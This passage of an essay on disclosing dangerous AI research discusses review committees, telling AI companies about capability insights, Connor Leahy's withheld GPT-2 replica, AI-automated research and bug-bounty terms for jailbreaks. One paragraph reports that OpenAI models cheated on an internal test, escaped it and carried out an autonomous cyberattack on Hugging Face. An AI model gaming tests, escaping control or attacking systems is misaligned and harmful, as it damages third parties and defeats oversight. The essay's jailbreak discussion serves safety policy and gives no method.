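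This right of appeal would be hard to use well. A critic who can't see the researcher's method can point to a missed date or to a reviewer who is an old friend of hers, but would struggle to show that the danger is exaggerated. Each appeal also reveals the secret to more people. With committees of three, at least two members of the second committee must be new. If each person is 95% likely to keep the secret, as in Conjecture's example, the chance that it stays safe falls from 86% with three people to 77% with five.

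The procedure specifies who must sit on the committee but not who chooses them. The researcher is a member herself and might invite two reviewers who usually agree with her. If the subject is a trade secret, a company's internal safety team can replace the outside expert, but important safety claims still require a named outside reviewer. For claims that could decide whether a company releases a system, Navaie asks for a standing body with recorded minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments. A standing body would be better for smaller cases too, because researchers couldn't pick their own reviewers.

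The rules have a larger gap for someone worried about the unilateralist's curse. The committee meets when somebody wants to withhold material, so an author who thinks her idea is harmless and wants to publish everything never has to consult it. The rules therefore do more to prevent needless secrecy than reckless publication. To prevent both, they would also have to require researchers to consult the committee before publishing certain kinds of result, such as any method that cuts training costs by more than half.

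Nobody yet knows whether the procedure would work. Navaie tested whether people could score papers against the code consistently. One person scored eight well-known papers, a second scored three of them, and the two mostly agreed. The test didn't measure whether a committee would make good decisions about dangerous ideas, and Navaie doesn't claim that the code has been validated.

A laboratory that adopted the code alone would also take on burdens that its rivals avoided. Navaie therefore hopes that conferences, funders and regulators will make parts of it compulsory. Until forums do the same, the researcher can still post her method on LessWrong without asking any of those bodies.

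## Arguments over telling an AI company

Instead of posting her training method, the researcher could take it to an AI company. Whether that is wise depends on what kind of information she is disclosing. Her method is a capability insight, as distinct from a flaw in one of the company's models or a forecast that its models will soon be able to do something dangerous.

### A flaw, a forecast and an insight

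A jailbreak is a way of getting a chatbot to answer questions that its maker trained it to refuse. Suppose the researcher finds one that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The chatbot runs on the company's own computers, so only the company can fix it, and anyone else who finds the jailbreak can use it until the company does. The company gains little from knowing about the jailbreak except the chance to fix it, so she should report it. She would have less reason to if the company had released the model for anyone to download, because it couldn't repair other people's copies.

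Suppose instead she concludes from published test scores that the company's next model will be able to break into bank networks without human help. The company can check this because, unlike her, it has the unreleased model, and it can tighten its safeguards before the launch. But the people building the model may also find her forecast encouraging and decide to train it harder at that skill.

Her method for cheaper training gives the company no flaw to fix, and the company could use it to build a stronger model without asking her anything more.

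### What a company can do with a warning

Companies do sometimes slow down when they learn that a model is dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026 after finding that Astra, an unreleased model, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI also introduced new safety practices. It released Astra in early September, so a warning like this may gain time for defences without stopping a launch. OpenAI had also found the danger itself, and might have taken longer to believe an outsider.

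Outsiders sometimes see the harm before the AI company does. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78*, OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from an internal test they were trying to cheat on. Hugging Face could see what the attack did to its servers, but OpenAI was in a far better position to find out why its models had carried it out.

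A company can also test a claim at a scale the researcher can't afford. If her training method fails on a large model, she can stop worrying and publish. But the company can only find out by training a large model with the method, and if it works, the company will have a stronger model before anyone has decided whether it should. Testing a jailbreak or a forecast is much safer because the company can use a model it already has.

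Finally, a company can warn others. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) describes how the company tells software makers about security flaws it discovers in their products. But a company may not pass on a flaw that someone else reports to it. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks anyone whose discovery affects several AI services to report it to each one separately.

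### How the teller loses control

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, warns against giving power to people whom nobody can hold accountable. His example is the atomic bomb. The physicists Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter that such a bomb was possible. By the end of the war, they had no say in how the United States used it. Szilárd petitioned Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, to let Japan accept or refuse terms of surrender before the bomb was used, but the petition never reached him. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law.

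Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Saunders concedes that the two men might not have been able to keep the idea secret. But he points out that even when an idea is known, somebody has to convince a government that an enormous industrial project can and should be done before it will start one.

An AI company that has to please investors needs less convincing to use a fivefold saving, and Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Managers might also use the method for reasons they consider honourable. Saunders describes a race as a situation in which someone does something otherwise bad because it is better for the world that they win than that someone else does. A manager who thinks this way can agree with the researcher that faster AI is dangerous and still conclude that his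 company should have her method before a rival finds it.

Agreeing with the researcher's fears doesn't make it easy for a company to stop. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that he believed no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If one company uses her method, its rivals will notice the better or cheaper product and may spend more to catch up or start looking for the method.

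A rival may also learn the method by hiring someone who knows it. Suppose that five people at the company learn the method, and that each has a 10% chance of moving to a rival within a year. The chance that at least one of them moves is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If forty people learn it, the chance is more than 98%. Their contracts probably forbid them to take trade secrets with them, but they can remember the idea, and nobody can easily prove where a rival got it.

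The employee she confides in may have little influence over what the company does. Saunders recalls that OpenAI planned to have a safety group advise on whether a model was safe enough to release, but the chief executive could overrule it. When he took proposals for change to people in power, he felt ignored. Many or all of the colleagues who had joined him in arguing against releasing the most dangerous models later left. If one of them had promised an outsider that OpenAI wouldn't misuse her idea, his successor might never have heard of the promise. Saunders adds that OpenAI could have fired a dissenting adviser and pressed him to sign one of the non-disparagement agreements it then used, giving up his right to explain why.

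The same dispute shows that staff can sometimes change a company's policy. The first draft of OpenAI's rules for dangerous models left open whether it would release a model that it knew to be at the highest level of risk. Saunders and several others argued that OpenAI should promise not to unless it could first reduce the risk, and he gives the company some credit for making that promise. An outsider who reports a flaw or a forecast can give such staff evidence, but one who reports a way to make models more capable gives their opponents something to sell.

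### Ways of limiting the risk

The researcher could tell only the company's safety team. That makes sense for a jailbreak, since handling those is part of the team's job. But for her method, the team would probably need help and computing power from the people who train the company's products, and the team's managers could reasonably ask what it was working on. If she wants the team to hide a very valuable idea from their employer, she is asking them to risk their jobs.

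She could agree terms first, such as that the company will use the method only to study how models work. Someone with authority to bind the company would have to sign, and a friendly researcher on the safety team doesn't have that authority. The company would also hesitate to sign before hearing the idea, because its own staff might already be working on something similar and she could later accuse them of taking hers. If she explained the idea to reassure the company, she would be disclosing it before any terms protected it.

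A dated note of the company's current work, left beforehand with a lawyer both sides trust, could solve this problem. The person disclosing the idea would still find the agreement hard to enforce, because outsiders can rarely tell how a company trained a model.

She could go to a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no models to sell. Saunders thinks that decisions which risk a disaster should at least involve people without a conflict of interest, and the institute's staff are more likely to meet that standard than a company's. They could also tell several companies about the same flaw. But Szilárd and Einstein warned the US government that an atomic bomb was possible, and it went on to build one. Officials who believe their country is in a race may want her method as much as any company does, so she should ask who else in the government would see it.

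Telling a single organisation about a dangerous idea also makes that organisation more powerful. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, warned that withholding research could leave a few wealthy groups and nations with disproportionate control over AI. They thought delay could still be worthwhile if people used the time to build defences. A company can do this after a private report of a jailbreak, but privately telling one leading company about a cheaper way to train models would mostly increase its lead.

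### Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2

In 2019 an outsider did talk to a company before releasing something the company thought dangerous. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 that February and held back the largest version. Connor Leahy, who later founded Conjecture, was then an undergraduate in Munich who had taught himself machine learning. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he described training a copy of that version, mostly in April and May. The work took around 200 hours and €600 to €800, and Google lent him the computing power through a programme for researchers. He said he would publish the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

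Leahy explained his reasons in a separate essay of about 11,000 words and asked anybody who disagreed to contact him. He expected a hostile response, but OpenAI got in touch almost immediately, and he spent an hour talking to three of its staff, Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. Leahy wrote that the staff "didn't come in accusing me in any way", in an account quoted in Ben Pace's LessWrong post *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. He learned that OpenAI had debated the decision much more than its announcement suggested, and Clark told him about the possible dangers and how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy was grateful but still wasn't convinced.

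Leahy changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped found under an earlier name. He came to believe that the precedent mattered more than GPT-2, because somebody would one day build something truly dangerous and researchers would need to have agreed on safety norms before then. Six days after his first essay, he announced that he would not release the model.

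In the second essay, Leahy asked the field to respect people's safety concerns and not to "penalize them for having such concerns", even if the concerns turned out to be wrong. He was mainly thinking of researchers who delay a release and fear that doing so will bring ridicule or end their careers. Gurkenglas's promise covers people who speak to him about a danger, whether or not they delay anything. The two groups have similar fears, but Leahy was asking the field to adopt a norm he thought it lacked.

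His copy also turned out to be much worse than he had thought. In an *Addendum*, he reported that OpenAI had helped him measure how well it predicted text. On one standard test, where lower is better, OpenAI's model scored 18.67 and his scored 43.79. On another, the scores were 8.63 and 109.47. He doubted his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already released, though he thought somebody might save computation by using it as a starting point. He later described his decision as mostly symbolic.

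The friendly reception probably kept the developer willing to listen, and it helped OpenAI find out what he had built. It can't explain why he came forward, because he announced his plan before he knew how anyone would react, and he still intended to publish after talking with OpenAI. One commenter on Pace's post guessed that the developer would have released the model out of spite if the same arguments had come with insults. Pace thought the developer would have listened anyway, because he had given serious answers even to sneering critics. This is only one case, and nobody knows what he would have done if OpenAI had threatened to sue him.

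OpenAI also had good reason to be polite to Leahy, a student who had set a release date. Another commenter thought Leahy should have emailed the company privately before issuing what the commenter called a public ultimatum. But Shlegeris confirmed to Pace that he would not have talked to Leahy if Leahy hadn't gone public. A private email might therefore have been more courteous, but Leahy might not have heard the one argument that persuaded him.

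Leahy's restraint kept a full-sized copy off the internet for a few months at most. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It called coordination "difficult, but possible", and noted that it was often unclear whom to contact at another organisation. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, then released the replica from Brown University. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* made the original available and reported no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that the replicas had made the secrecy pointless, while others praised OpenAI for starting a discussion about norms.

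Leahy went on to co-found EleutherAI, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. The group first aimed to build an open copy of GPT-2's successor, so he still supported openness. Clark left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, now one of its main rivals. If Leahy had told those three people a trade secret in confidence, one of them would soon have been working for a competitor.

### When AI systems do some of the research

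Leahy needed two months to turn a published description into a poor copy of a model. AI companies now hand some of this kind of work to AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic stated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI claimed to have an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

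Smaller companies are automating research too. Import AI (2026), Clark's newsletter, described Locus, a system from the startup Intology. On PostTrainBench, which measures how much an AI system can improve another model after that model's initial training, Locus running on Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 44.7%, compared with 34.1% for Opus 5 alone. Intology also claims that, with more computation, Locus trained versions of a small model that together beat the version released by the model's developers.

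Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would need 24 months to find the researcher's method for itself and another 6 to use it in a product. If she tells the company today, the product appears in 6 months instead of 30, two years sooner. If AI researchers cut the search to 6 months and the development to 1, and she tells the company, the product appears in 1 month instead of 7, only six months sooner.

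Her decision therefore matters less than it used to, at least measured in months. But once she tells the company, everyone else has one month instead of six to object or prepare. If she agrees to terms that let her withdraw permission after 60 days, the product will already be on sale by then. Six months may also matter more than they used to, because the company's AI systems can do more research in that time.

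The smaller figure assumes that AI systems would find her idea without help. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis is sceptical about how far today's methods can go, even if a company's AI systems improve themselves and quickly reach the limit of those methods. Ruthenis thinks that current models still need far more data than people do to learn a skill, and that they generalise badly. If so, automated research may soon find most improvements to existing methods but miss whatever would replace them. An outsider with a new approach would then be giving a company something its own systems couldn't. But the researcher has changed one part of an existing training method, which is the kind of improvement those systems are more likely to find.

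### Where companies accept reports

The large companies have formal channels for reporting flaws. Anthropic added the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) to its older policy on security flaws. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary reward for biological jailbreaks into a permanent programme. It also runs a security programme through the company Bugcrowd, under terms dated July 2024. Both companies treat ways of breaking into their computers differently from ways of getting around a model's training.

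| Channel | What the reporter gets | What the reporter must keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security flaws | No legal action if Anthropic judges that she acted in good faith, protection of her name, and a reply within three working days | The flaw, until Anthropic gives written notice |
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | Up to $35,000 | The jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it, unless it consents |
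| OpenAI, security flaws | Legal protection, unless she makes threats | The flaw, until OpenAI agrees, which it aims to do within 90 days |
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | $50,000 for one that defeats the whole test | Whatever her non-disclosure agreement covers |

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who may join their programmes for biological jailbreaks, and pay for universal ones, which work on a wide range of questions. They promise less to someone who finds another sort of jailbreak. Anthropic gives an email address for such reports, but its promise not to sue is in its policy on security flaws, which excludes tests of its models. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, which covers attacks that hijack an AI agent at least half the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy.

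Google also excludes jailbreaks from its AI reward programme but encourages people to report them, according to SecurityWeek. It asks for much less secrecy, and *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says the company doesn't try to control which flaws people disclose or how. Someone who fears that a company will suppress her discovery would prefer those terms, while someone who fears that others will copy it might prefer a non-disclosure agreement.

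Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse legal protection to people who make threats, and both require reports of security flaws to be unconditional. Anthropic also asks people who report flaws to mention any plans to publish. Somebody who followed Leahy's example and set a public deadline would have to word it as a plan rather than a demand.

These promises mostly concern lawsuits. They wouldn't stop a company from turning the reporter down for a job, and they don't limit how it uses what she reports. Anthropic reserves the right to use everything people submit to its jailbreak programme, indefinitely, for safety research, "model development" and related purposes. Someone reporting a jailbreak wants the company to use the report. But if the researcher included her training method in a report, she would be agreeing to the use she is worried about.

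None of these reward programmes offers terms for a capability insight. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also mentions open channels with the research community, and she could use one to ask whom to talk to. She would have to negotiate her own terms with that person before revealing the method.
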